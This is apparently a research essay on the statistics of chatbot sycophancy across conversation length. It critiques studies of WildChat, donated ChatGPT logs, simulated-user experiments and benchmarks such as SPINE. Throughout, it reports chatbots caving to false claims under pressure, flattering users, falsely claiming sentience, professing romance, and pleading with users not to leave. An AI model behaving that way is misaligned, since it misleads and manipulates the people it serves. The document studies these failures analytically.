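Users also differ in how much they expect from a chatbot and how long they will work to get it. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) sampled 1,000 random English transcripts from WildChat for each of the 27 months from May 2023 to July 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each transcript and looked for 17 behaviours that suggest skill, such as refining a request over several messages, and seven that suggest the opposite, such as accepting answers passively. It then rated the user's fluency as high, moderate, low or minimal. Removing two large groups of near-identical transcripts left 20,969.

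| | Minimal fluency | High fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Average task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Conversations in which the user works iteratively with the model | under 1% | 93% |
| Conversations with at least one failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of those failures that are visible | 12% | 59% |

Fluent users bring harder tasks, and they say so when an answer is wrong, whereas most failures in less fluent users' conversations go unmentioned. Potts and Sudhof expect more fluent users to have longer conversations, but they don't report the number of turns at each fluency level.

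If they are right, long conversations will look worse even when the model doesn't get worse as a conversation goes on. Suppose that the failure rates in the table applied at every length, and that highly fluent users wrote 5% of short conversations and half of long ones, with users of minimal fluency writing the rest. Then 26% of short conversations and 44% of long ones would contain a failure, and the difference would come entirely from who was writing and what they had asked for.

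Part of the difference between the groups comes from the scoring, though. Claude judged fluency from the transcript, and a user who sends only one message can't refine the request in later ones. A user whose first answer is perfect also has nothing to correct. An expert who asked a clear question, got what they needed and left might therefore score low, and a high fluency score partly reflects that the conversation continued because something needed fixing.

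The evidence that fluent users succeed more on hard tasks comes mainly from a regression, a statistical model that separates the contributions of several factors. With complexity and the number of turns held constant, each step up the four-point fluency scale multiplies the odds of a failure-free conversation by about 1.12, a modest effect. Each additional turn has a much larger effect, multiplying the odds by about 0.79, but more turns also give more chances for a failure. Users also often write again to repair a failure, so holding the number of turns constant raises the same problem as controlling for pushback.

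Anthropic's Economic Index report for March 2026 avoids some of this circularity by measuring experience from the date a user signed up. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had joined at least six months earlier were more likely to work iteratively. Their conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, or about 3 points when compared with newer users' conversations about the same narrow tasks. This is consistent with the higher failure rate among fluent users, because the two studies judged success differently. Potts and Sudhof count a mistake the user notices and fixes as a failure, but Claude, which judged success in Anthropic's study, could still rate the conversation as successful.

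Anthropic points out that the comparison leaves out people who signed up a year ago and gave up on Claude. Experienced users may do better because they have learned, or because people who did badly stopped using Claude.

Skilled users challenge the model more often, which gives it more chances to capitulate. Their challenges are also more likely to be correct, so more of the model's reversals are justified. A researcher who counted every reversal as capitulation would find more of it in long conversations, even though some of those reversals happened because users caught mistakes.

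### How much do heavy users contribute?

Karnam and colleagues found that about 95% of users in the larger WildChat release had only one conversation. Of the 2.6 million users, 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. A random sample of 300 of these users averaged 2.6 turns per conversation, compared with 1.7 for the whole release. Those 300 make up about 0.01% of all users but wrote 4% of all turns. If they are typical of the 837, the full group wrote about 12%.

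Some of these heavy users may be software. Potts and Sudhof estimate that over 200,000 WildChat transcripts begin with the same instruction, which tells the model it is a character in a group chat for an online game. They suspect that someone was running a bot through the free service. Later messages in the same transcript seem to come from different players, so one of these conversations may have several users.

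The 300 ChatGPT users in Karnam and colleagues' own study are more clearly people, because the researchers recruited them through Prolific and asked them to request their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donate it. The study required the same minimum activity of 100 conversations and 90 days, so it includes only regular users. They averaged 6.0 turns per conversation, with a standard deviation of 17.8. By the earlier formula for sampling messages, a randomly chosen turn in these logs comes, on average, from a conversation of about 59 turns.

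The collection holds 138,231 conversations, an average of 461 per person, and conversations by the same person tend to resemble each other. Someone who enjoys arguing will probably argue in many of them. Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, *ρ*, that runs from 0 if a person's conversations are no more alike than anyone else's to 1 if they are identical. With *N* conversations and *m* per user, the data are worth about as much as

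*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*)

independent conversations. If *ρ* were 0.1 for capitulation, the 138,231 conversations would be worth only about 2,900. However many more those 300 people donated, the figure could never exceed 3,000, which is 300 divided by 0.1. Uneven contributions would usually reduce it further. A margin of error that treats every conversation as independent would be about seven times too narrow.

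The same caution applies to coding logs. Baumann and colleagues have about 30 sessions from each of 589 users, and around 16% of the sessions come from the code repository of Entire.io, the company whose tool records them. Users pushed back 74% of the time in a group of prompts about debugging version-control records, one of the two highest rates in the study. But 61% of the prompts in that group come from the Entire.io repository, so the rate may reflect one team's habits or one awkward project more than the task.

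Turns are most concentrated in the Replika conversations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* includes 47 of these conversations, with about 26,000 turns in total. Of the 47, 24 have 30 turns or fewer and together hold at most 720 turns, so the other 23 hold more than 97% of the total. If one person with a conversation of several thousand turns liked to be contradicted, the rate of sycophancy across all Replika turns would fall noticeably. The paper therefore bases its analysis on the 47 conversations instead of treating each turn as a separate observation.

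### Does the choice of model or subscription matter?

People with different tasks also choose different models, so the mix of models differs between short and long conversations. Anthropic reports that users with paid accounts on Claude's website chose Opus, then the most capable class of Claude model, for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. The difference between products is larger in the June 2026 report, where Opus served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork.

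If more capable models are firmer and people use them for longer jobs, long conversations will look firmer than they would if every conversation used the same model. If the more capable models are more accommodating, the bias is reversed. Either effect could appear in a log that combines free and paid accounts, since free users may have fewer models to choose from and reach their message limit sooner. There is little direct evidence on how conversation length varies with subscription.

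Comparing models over time can also mean comparing different tasks. In the donated ChatGPT histories, the share of conversations about programming was 52% lower with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, while the share involving role-play was 186% higher. If GPT-4o capitulated more often than GPT-3.5 in these logs, the difference could partly reflect this change in tasks.

### An example with coding and companionship

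Suppose a service hosts 900 coding conversations and 100 companionship conversations, each lasting 2, 10 or 50 turns. The model capitulates in 2% of coding replies and 8% of companionship replies, regardless of conversation length.

| Length | Coding conversations | Companionship conversations | Companionship share | Capitulation rate, all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 750 | 10 | 1% | 2.1% |
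| 10 turns | 140 | 30 | 18% | 3.1% |
| 50 turns | 10 | 60 | 86% | 7.1% |

The pooled rate more than triples as conversations get longer, because most short conversations are about code and most long ones are for companionship. A developer who kept an agent working for fifty turns would face the same 2% risk per reply as at the start. Analysing the two tasks separately removes the trend.

The task may change during a real conversation. BusinessGhana's *Low usage of AI for companionship* quotes Anthropic's observation that longer counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship. If researchers label each conversation by what it became, they will count some of the longest coaching conversations as companionship. This will distort the mix of lengths in both groups, so comparing short and long conversations within either group may still mislead.

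The capitulation rate also depends on how researchers treat tasks in which capitulation is impossible. Suppose the service also has 70 conversations of 50 turns in which people revise short stories and the model never has a position to abandon. The capitulation rate at 50 turns stays at 7.1% if researchers exclude those replies, but falls to 3.6% if they count them as firm.

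## Does the model's own behaviour keep people talking?

Two people with the same task may write different numbers of messages because the chatbot treats them differently. A warm or admiring reply can make someone want to carry on. If sycophancy lengthens conversations in this way, long conversations will contain more of it even if length has no effect on the model. This is *reverse causation*, where the supposed effect is the cause.

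Sycophancy can also shorten a conversation, because a user who is arguing with a chatbot has less to argue about once it agrees. The effect presumably depends on what the user came for.

In a mixed log, the two effects can cancel out. Suppose half of a service's users want company and half want to win an argument, and both groups receive equally many sycophantic replies. After a sycophantic reply, 80% of the users who want company and 30% of the arguers write again. After a plain reply, 60% and 50% do. Across the whole log, 55% of users write again after either kind of reply, so sycophancy appears not to affect length even though it affects both groups.

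### What came after romantic messages?

Moore and colleagues studied the donated logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. They drew up 28 codes for things a message might contain, such as a claim to be sentient or an expression of romantic interest, and used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to apply the codes to all 391,562 messages. For each code, they estimated how much longer the rest of the conversation was after a message with the code than after one without it.

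The rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. The seven codes with the largest positive estimates also included claims that the user's ideas had grand significance and false claims about what the chatbot could do.

The labels are much better for some of these codes than for others. The test set had 560 messages, just 20 for each code. Gemini agreed with the majority of three human raters at a kappa of 0.566, and the raters agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.613. The raters confirmed 11 of the 12 messages that Gemini had labeled as romantic interest from the chatbot, and 13 of the 14 it had labeled as false claims of sentience. But they confirmed only 5 of 14 for false claims about ability and 4 of 13 for grand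 significance, so the estimates for those two codes are hard to interpret.

None of the 28 codes covers the chatbot backing down in a disagreement. Six cover sycophancy, and the most common, affirming or encouraging the user, applied to 65% of the chatbot's messages in the average participant's logs. The results on romance and sentience therefore concern a chatbot acting like a partner or a person, which is quite different from backing down about cooked rice.

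### What does the regression compare?

For each code, Moore and colleagues fitted the equation

log(remaining messages) = β₀ + β₁ · code + β₂ · *f* + error

where *code* is 1 if the message has the code and 0 if not, and *f* is the fraction of the conversation already completed. The "more than twice as long" comes from β₁.

The difficulty lies in *f*. If a conversation has *N* messages in total, the number remaining is *N* · (1 − *f*), so

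log(remaining messages) = log *N* + log(1 − *f*)

Once the equation accounts for *f*, most of the variation left to explain comes from *N*, the total length of the conversation. Message 150 of a 200-message conversation and message 15 of a 20-message conversation are both three quarters of the way through, but the first has 50 messages after it and the second has 5. If romantic messages are more common in 200-message conversations than in 20-message ones, for any reason, β₁ will be positive.

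Suppose a collection has 100 conversations of 20 messages and 10 conversations of 200. Romantic messages make up 2% of the short conversations and 10% of the long ones, spread evenly from start to finish, and they don't make anyone stay longer. The short conversations then contain 40 romantic messages and the long ones 200, while the other messages are split about equally between the two groups. In the regression, romantic messages would still predict a remaining conversation about 2.3 times as long.

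If the equation captured position fully, reversing the order of the messages in every conversation would leave β₁ unchanged. β₁ therefore cannot show whether romance leads to many more messages or appears after many messages. It would be more informative to take users who had all written, say, 20 messages and compare how many more they wrote depending on what the twentieth reply contained.

The equation also adjusts imperfectly for position because it is linear in *f*, while log(1 − *f*) falls slowly at first and steeply near the end. This inflates the estimates for codes that are most common in the middle of a conversation. If a code were twice as common in the middle half as in the first and last quarters, and equally common in short and long conversations, the regression would still associate it with a remainder about 10% longer. That bias is too small to explain the romance result, but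 it could matter for codes with smaller estimates.

### Are some participants simply more romantic and more talkative?

The equation has no term for who was writing. If one person has long romantic conversations and another has short practical ones, the difference between them counts as evidence that romance predicts length. Moore and colleagues allowed for the resemblance between messages by the same participant when they calculated the margins of error, but this does not change β₁.

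Conversation length differed greatly between participants. Among the 14 who supplied more than one conversation, each participant's median length ranged from 6 messages to 196 (3 to 98 turns). The three most prolific participants wrote or received 57% of all the messages, and their median lengths were 31, 106 and 196 messages, compared with 14 for the whole collection. Because so few people supplied so much of the data, even the published margins of error may be too narrow.

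Romantic messages from the chatbots also seem to have been concentrated among the heaviest users. The chatbot expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of its messages to the average participant. But the 45,086 such messages make up about 23% of everything the chatbots wrote, assuming they wrote half of all messages. The overall share can be this much higher only if people with more messages tended to receive a larger share of romantic ones.

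Giving each participant a separate baseline would remove these differences, because it would compare a person's romantic messages only with that person's other messages. It would not remove differences between one person's conversations. Somebody might role-play a love affair in one chat and ask about a recipe in another, and the first would be longer even if the chatbot's declarations had no effect.

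### Which came first, the attachment or the long conversation?

Moore and colleagues suggest in their abstract that these topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement", and later call for research that can establish cause. Their regression supports this cautious wording, but not the stronger claim in their conclusion that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations".

Some of the case summaries describe long use that began before any romance. One participant was writing a screenplay at length, grew attached to a recurring character and had the chatbot play that character. Romantic feelings developed after the chatbot produced love letters. Another started by asking for career advice, came to work through personal matters mainly with the chatbot, and eventually planned a wedding with one of its characters. Both participants had a reason to write a great deal before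 the romance began. The romance may well have prolonged their use after that, but a comparison of romantic and unromantic messages would count the earlier use as an effect of the romance too.

The timing of the longest conversations also fits poorly with the simple idea that growing attachment makes each conversation longer than the last. Of the 14 participants with more than one conversation, 12 had their longest in the first half of their history. One of those 12 had a 5,067-message conversation near the very beginning. People may still have become more attached as their conversations got shorter, for instance because they had learned to carry the chatbot's "personality" into a new chat.

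The estimates for romance are also similar whichever side expresses it. Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do so within the next three messages. The usual rate covers all participants, including those who hardly ever discussed romance, so the figure partly reflects which users were talking. Still, it shows that the two sides' behaviour is closely linked, so a count of the chatbot's declarations hardly measures what it did on its own initiative.

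Users can also choose which reply to continue from by editing their messages or regenerating replies. ChatGPT stores each version as a separate branch, and Moore and colleagues kept the branch that the export marked as current or, if it marked none, the deepest one. Suppose a user receives two unaffectionate replies, regenerates until the chatbot says it loves them, and then writes for another hour. The analysed log would contain only the loving reply and the long conversation after it, and the user's wish for that reply would explain both.

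### Does a more flattering chatbot get more messages?

An experiment can avoid these problems by assigning the chatbot's manner at random. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten decisions to make, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to divide savings between a bank account and shares. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide without help, talk to an ordinary chatbot or talk to a more sycophantic one.

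The two chatbots had the same instructions except for one sentence, which told the sycophantic version to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. Of the considerations the sycophantic version raised, 77% supported the participant's leaning, compared with 62% for the ordinary version.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,030 | 5,009 |
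| User messages per conversation | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Words written by the user | 84 | 83 |
| Minutes per conversation | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Users who ended before the time limit | 87% | 87% |

Participants sent the sycophantic chatbot about 0.2 fewer messages per conversation on average, a drop of about 4%. Conlon and Schwardmann do not report a test of this difference, but it is unlikely to be chance, given a standard deviation of 1.9 messages and about 5,000 conversations in each group. The number of words fell by only about 1%, so participants were mostly dividing a similar amount of writing into fewer messages.

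This is evidence that adding sycophancy doesn't always lengthen a conversation. It is weak evidence about when people choose to stop, because nobody could leave in the first two and a half minutes and everyone had to finish within four. Participants also knew that the half of them whose conversations were most engaged and relevant would earn a bonus. Under these rules, the number of messages mostly measures how quickly people wrote back.

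The difference may come from the chatbot's questions rather than its agreement, since a question gives the user something to answer and a reply like "trust that instinct" does not. In the four pairs of sample conversations that Conlon and Schwardmann publish, the ordinary chatbot asks the user a question in three and the sycophantic one asks none. In the ordinary conversation about a paid counting task, the user sends ten messages, working through how long each table takes and whether the work would be tedious. In the sycophantic one, the user sends three, the last a thank-you. These are different people who leaned in opposite directions, so the pair only illustrates what might be happening.

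In one exchange from the donated logs, the chatbot tells the user that their thought about AI and stillness has huge potential, then asks whether to explore it more deeply. If the user replies, either the praise or the invitation could be the reason. Moore and colleagues don't code invitations to continue separately, so their results can't distinguish between the two. An experiment could do so by comparing flattering and plain answers, each with and without a closing question.

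### Is wanting to come back the same as writing more?

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants whether they would like a later conversation to use the same chatbot or a different one. A random 1% of participants would have one of their choices carried out, which gave everyone some reason to answer honestly. About 65% of answers favoured the same chatbot. Sycophancy lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, but this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. It also lowered ratings of usefulness by 0.07 points and enjoyment by 0.03 points on a five-point scale, and both differences were significant.

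People did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot, but Conlon and Schwardmann note that users may still prefer some sycophancy to none. Their ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, as were all 54 other models they tested, in the sense that each raised more points for the user's leaning than against it. They think companies may already have settled on about the level users like. They also cite an experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) that compared a sycophantic chatbot with a deliberately anti-sycophantic one. People could dislike both extremes, in which case their apparent preference would depend on which two versions a researcher compared.

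The underlying model mattered more. Conversations were again assigned at random, half to GPT-4o and half to the newer GPT-5.2, and participants were about 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot after talking to GPT-5.2. People who used AI at least weekly also rated the conversations as 0.43 standard deviations more useful than less frequent users did, although random assignment gave both groups the same mixture of chatbots. We would therefore expect heavy users to seem to enjoy their conversations more in a chat log, even if the chatbot behaved identically towards everyone.

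Neither question measured whether people would continue a conversation. Someone may return to a chatbot every morning and leave after one answer each time. If a more pleasant chatbot led a user to have five two-turn conversations a week instead of three, their weekly turns would rise from six to ten, but their average conversation would still have two. Willingness to return affects how many conversations a user contributes to a log, but it affects the length of those conversations only if the user also stays longer each time.

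A three-minute chat with an unfamiliar chatbot is weak evidence about attachments that form over months. The donated logs that have timestamps cover between 346 and 1,006 days. Someone might find extra agreement slightly irritating when discussing a savings decision, but be reluctant to end a conversation with an equally agreeable chatbot after confiding in it for a year.

Goodbyes may be a better place to look for evidence that a model's behaviour keeps people talking. *Emotional manipulation by AI companions* (2025), cited by Moore and colleagues, found that companion apps use emotionally manipulative tactics when people try to end a conversation. Since these users have already said they want to leave, a company could randomly vary the app's reply and count the messages each user sends afterwards. Random assignment would make the groups' conversations similar up to the goodbye.

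Even a large effect of this kind would not by itself show that users wanted to stay, since "I said I have to go" and an angry complaint about being made to feel guilty both count as further messages. A few extra turns at the end would also do little to explain why one conversation lasts fifty turns and another two. And because a chatbot that pleads with someone not to leave is resisting what the user wants, it could lengthen conversations without making them more sycophantic in the sense used here, let alone more likely to contain a capitulation.

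### When agreement ends the argument

In the political experiment by Bisbee and colleagues, agreement shortened conversations because the researchers told the simulated users to stop once they had convinced the chatbot. A DeepSeek model played these users, who had five political identities and three tones, and argued with ChatGPT about immigration, vaccines and elections. The researchers ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times. They told the simulated users to end the chat with one codeword if they had convinced ChatGPT, and with another if they judged that it would never be convinced.

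The length of each argument therefore depended partly on how soon ChatGPT agreed. If real users also leave once the model agrees, as in the earlier example, the rate at which it gives in per turn could fall with conversation length even if the model was becoming easier to persuade.

Agreement seems to have come fairly soon. The supplement's regressions cover 30,490 observations of how similar the two sides' wording was, and 5,303 of these appear to be the opening exchange on a topic, which suggests that arguments averaged about six exchanges. Between 50% and 98% of conversations ended with the codeword for agreement, depending on the user's identity and tone. With each identity weighted equally, the average was 87% for sympathetic users, 82% for curious ones and 67% for confrontational ones.

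These figures don't measure how often the model capitulated, because a conversation can end in agreement without the model changing its position. For example, if a simulated liberal argues that American elections are secure, ChatGPT probably agreed from the start. The simulated user also had to judge for itself whether it had won, and may have mistaken a polite acknowledgement for a change of mind.

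The user's and chatbot's wording grew only slightly more alike during conversations. Bisbee and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts and is higher when their meanings are closer. It rose by 0.0016 per turn, after accounting for topic, topic order, and the user's identity and tone. Ten turns would add 0.016, whereas the averages for different combinations of identity and tone ranged from 0.70 to 0.79. Most of the change came in conversations with extreme conservatives, whose wording started furthest from the chatbot's.

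The stopping rule may hide some of this convergence. If the chatbot's wording is closest to the user's when it agrees, the most similar conversations end early and later averages include only the rest. But similarity can also rise without sycophancy, because the simulated user may pick up the chatbot's phrases, or both sides may settle on one narrow point.

Comparing the opening exchanges of successive topics avoids part of this problem, because Bisbee and colleagues randomised the topic order and every topic has an opening exchange, however soon the argument ends. In those exchanges, similarity was about 0.01 higher for each topic the pair had already discussed. The estimate is uncertain, but its direction matches the rise within conversations.

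Bisbee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Grok reached agreement in fewer turns than ChatGPT, but more of its conversations ran to the maximum length. It was, if anything, less likely than ChatGPT to agree with the conservative side of an issue. So a chatbot that agrees sooner, and therefore has shorter arguments, does not necessarily agree more often.

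Real people may not behave like these simulated users. The link between length and capitulation becomes more negative if people stop once the chatbot admits it was wrong, and more positive if they go on to their next complaint. To find out which is more common, researchers would need to record how people respond after the model gives in, including how often they send no further message.

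## What happens when researchers set the length instead of the user?

Researchers can remove the user's choice to continue by setting each conversation's length in advance. If every conversation in an experiment has an *assigned length* of ten turns, the same conversations are present at turn one and turn ten, so a difference between the first and tenth replies can't be due to some users leaving early.

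In the earlier example with 800 calm and 200 contested conversations, the capitulation rate in the log rose from 3.6% at turn one to 9.6% at turn ten, although no conversation became riskier. If researchers set every conversation to ten turns, *S(t)* in the formula for the pooled rate equals 1 for both groups, so the rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6% at every turn. A rise in such an experiment would have to come from something within the conversations.

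Even when researchers set the length, its effects could have several causes. By the tenth turn of an argument, the user has objected repeatedly, the model has much more text in its context, and some of that text may reveal personal information. Experiments on length differ in which of these they vary.

### Does a long history change the answer to the same question?

One way to test whether a chatbot drifts toward seeking approval is to ask it the same question in a new chat and at the end of a long one. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) ran this test with real users' conversation histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask a chatbot, keeping everything in one conversation. They sent an average of 90 queries each, and the average history contained 34,416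 tokens.

The researchers then put ten questions about personal conflicts to five models. They adapted the questions from Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each question ended with some version of "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it never suggested that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o graded the replies and agreed with the majority of three human raters on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

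Each model answered with no history, after a participant's real history, and with a condensed "memory profile" of the participant drawn from that history. It also answered after text as long as the real history from UltraChat, a collection of machine-written conversations about facts and writing tasks, which contained nothing about the participant. The table shows the sycophancy rate with no history and the change from that rate, in percentage points, in the other conditions. A dash means that Jain and colleagues do not highlight an increase.

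| Model | No history | Unrelated text | Real history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | – | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | – | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |

In GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, unrelated text increased sycophancy about as much as a real history did. The increase therefore doesn't require knowledge of the user, or earlier flattery or argument. Length alone may matter, but the style of the UltraChat conversations could also contribute.

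The memory profiles had the largest effect in three of the models, even though they were condensed versions of the histories. Jain and colleagues suspect that the accompanying instruction to personalise the answer matters more than the history itself. On a service that keeps such profiles, the first reply in a new chat could be more sycophantic than the ninetieth reply in a chat without one, so the turn number would be a poor guide to how much personal context the model has.

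GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change with either a real history or a profile. In a separate test, participants rated how closely two models' explanations of political topics matched their own views, and having a history again made no significant difference overall. The match was closer when the model could accurately infer a participant's politics from the history. But whether it could do so depended on what participants had chosen to talk about, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the comparison with and without a history.

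The Llama figures also have a selection problem. The model produced gibberish with some contexts, so the researchers excluded 55% of the unrelated texts and 38% of the real histories. The 15-point and 25-point increases therefore come from different sets of remaining contexts.

The increases in the table are also less certain than they look. The regression allows the effect to differ for men and for liberals, so the estimates strictly describe only the eight participants who were neither. The differences between the groups were not significant, but a study of 38 people could easily miss a real difference.

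Participants still decided how much to write, and sent from 14 to 277 queries. This doesn't undermine the comparison of the same question with and without a history, because the researchers controlled whether the history was included. But comparing participants who had long histories with those who had short ones would reintroduce selection bias. Since nobody objected to the model's answers to the test questions, the experiment measures general sycophancy rather than capitulation.

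### What do 25 turns of objections do?

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) directly tested repeated objection. They gave models 100 questions that rest on a false belief, such as the idea that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and 100 requests for advice that rest on a stereotype. A second language model played a user who was sure of the mistaken belief. After each reply, it chose from 24 tactics and wrote a new one-sentence argument. Each conversation could last up to 25 turns, and the second model's instructions did not allow it to concede.

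A judge model scored how firmly each reply held the correct position. A model *collapsed* when it asserted the false belief as a general truth in its own voice, a strict standard that excludes partial concessions. The table shows the percentage of false-belief conversations in which the model had collapsed by each turn, for the four commercial models.

| Model | Wrong at turn 1 | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 15 | By turn 20 | By turn 25 |
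|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 | 93 | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 50 | 76 | 85 | 90 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 42 | 62 | 70 | 72 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 25 | 45 | 53 | 58 | 65 |

The models' conversations about stereotypes collapsed less often, with 0% to 41% collapsing by turn five and 20% to 62% by turn 25.

These are cumulative rates of *first* collapse. Each conversation ends when the model collapses, so the curve can't fall, and it would rise even if the model's risk of collapsing stayed the same at every turn. The rates include conversations in which the model didn't state the correct position at the start, which are not capitulations. They also don't show what share of replies at turn 25 are wrong, or whether a model would have recovered if the conversation had continued.

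The same figures give a rough risk per turn. If *H* conversations are still holding at the start of a stretch of *k* turns and *H′* at the end, the average risk per turn is 1 − (*H′*/*H*)^(1/*k*). This leaves out conversations that were wrong at turn one.

| Model | Turns 2–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 32% | 11% | 6% | 0% |
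| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% | 14% | 9% | 8% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 8% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | 6% | 3% | 2% | 4% |

The risk of collapse at each turn mostly declines in later turns, while the cumulative curve keeps rising. Counting stops at the first collapse, which removes the hardest questions early, so the decline doesn't mean that the models become firmer.

The increase for Gemini is more informative, because if each conversation's risk stayed constant, differences between questions could only make the observed risk fall. At a steady 15% per turn, about 27 of the 49 conversations that had not collapsed by turn five would have done so by turn ten. Instead, 42 did, so the risk must have grown within at least some conversations. The same seems to have happened with GPT-5.6 Terra on stereotypes, where no conversation had collapsed by turn five but ten had by turn ten.

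This is good evidence that sustained pressure can make a model more likely to give in, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the simulated user had to bring a new argument each time. When Tang and colleagues replaced these arguments with fixed scripts, DeepSeek's collapse rate at turn five was 20% instead of 50%. When they restricted the simulated user to four tactics, the rate was 33%. All three conditions had the same number of turns, so the difference came from what the user wrote.

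Emotional appeals had the strongest link to weakening. The model's position weakened after 44.3% of them, compared with 26.2% across all tactics. But the simulated user chose its tactics in response to the conversation, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening. The judge's verdicts are also uncertain because Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge, the simulated user and one of the models tested, although a human annotator agreed with its verdict on 88 of 100 sampled replies.

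*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used more ordinary conversations about work, health, family and other subjects. It counts each message as a turn, so its ten-turn conversations have five turns in the sense used here. The share of its 390 scenarios with at least one sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On average, models changed a supported position under pressure alone, which is close to the definition of capitulation, in 33% of conversations.

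Pulipaka and colleagues report that 94% of the failures their judge cited came after the first of the five replies, compared with the 80% expected if failures were spread evenly. The scenarios are also designed so that the user's pressure builds, which would produce some increase in failures even if the model responded to each objection independently.

These rates are higher than a random set of conversations would give, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed either, kept one it had failed. Instructions mattered more than length. When the researchers told Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its failure rate over the same five turns fell from 64.4% to 7.4%.

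### Does a second turn give a second chance to yield?

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) compared one-turn and two-turn conversations about 500 medical questions, using five open-weight models and 1.2 million trials. In the one-turn trials, the user stated a false claim and asked the question in the same message. In the two-turn trials, the user first asked the question alone, then disputed the answer with the false claim. When the user cited no evidence, the sycophancy rate was 1.99% in one-turn trials and 8.69% in two-turn trials.

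This is not because the extra reply gives the model another chance to accept the false claim. In both kinds of trial, only one reply comes after the claim. Even two chances at 1.99% each would give a rate of only about 3.9%.

The two-turn trials do give the model one chance to *capitulate*, while the one-turn trials give it none, because a model that has not yet answered has no position to abandon. The one-turn rate of 1.99% measures how often models accepted a false claim, and the two-turn rate of 8.69% how often they gave up a correct answer. Ping and colleagues therefore analyse the two conditions separately, although they also describe sycophancy as more common in multi-turn conversations.

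The two-turn trials also differ in that the user rejects the answer and asks whether the model is sure, which is more confrontational than asking whether a belief is correct. In these trials, the judge could also count a substantial retreat from the first answer as sycophancy, whereas a one-turn reply had to adopt the false claim. The two-turn rate also excludes the 10% of trials in which the first answer was wrong. This exclusion probably narrows the gap, because a false claim is more likely to succeed on questions the model gets wrong.

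The size of the gap between one-turn and two-turn trials depends on the objection. When the user claimed support from several experts and an invented set of guidelines, the sycophancy rate rose to 3.08% in one-turn trials and fell to 5.67% in two-turn trials. The two-turn rate was then less than twice the one-turn rate, down from more than four times. One of the five models, GPT-OSS-120B, was slightly less sycophantic in two-turn trials even without cited evidence. Ping and colleagues also note that SycEval, an earlier benchmark that used questions from the same medical collection, found more sycophancy when the false claim came in the first message.

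### What if everyone stayed?

In the invented exchange about cooked rice, one user accepted the chatbot's answer and closed the window. An experiment like Tang and colleagues' would keep that user arguing for another 24 turns. Its results show what would happen if everyone stayed and kept objecting, including people who would otherwise have been convinced, lost interest or gone to bed. This is useful for testing whether a model can withstand pressure, but it can't show how often users will apply that much.

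Letting simulated users decide when to stop does not solve the problem if they are more patient than people. The simulated customers in the Nubank study could leave once they had achieved their goal or decided they could not. Alcobaça and colleagues found a median of 6 user turns in the simulations and 3 in production. Only 16.4% of simulated customers finished within two turns, compared with 36.8% of real ones. The gap would presumably be wider without the cap of eight turns, which 25.2% of the simulations reached. The simulated customers also wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers.

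An agent has more chances to capitulate in a longer conversation. A company that used simulations longer than its real conversations to estimate how many customers see a capitulation could therefore get too high a figure, even if the agent treated simulated and real customers identically. At a constant risk of 3% per reply, the estimate could be 17% when the true figure is 9%.

### Why selection is not the log rate minus the experimental rate

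These experiments show that earlier text and sustained objection can make some models more sycophantic, and that the effect does not depend on users choosing to stay. In some cases, though, a long history made no significant difference. Subtracting the rate of sycophancy in an experiment from the rate in a log would not reliably measure selection.

This works for the original calm and contested conversations, where there is no drift and selection accounts for the whole 6-point difference at turn ten. If the risk in contested conversations instead grows from 10% at turn one to 20% at turn ten, while the risk in calm ones stays at 2%, the rate at turn ten is 5.6% with an assigned length and 19.0% in the log.

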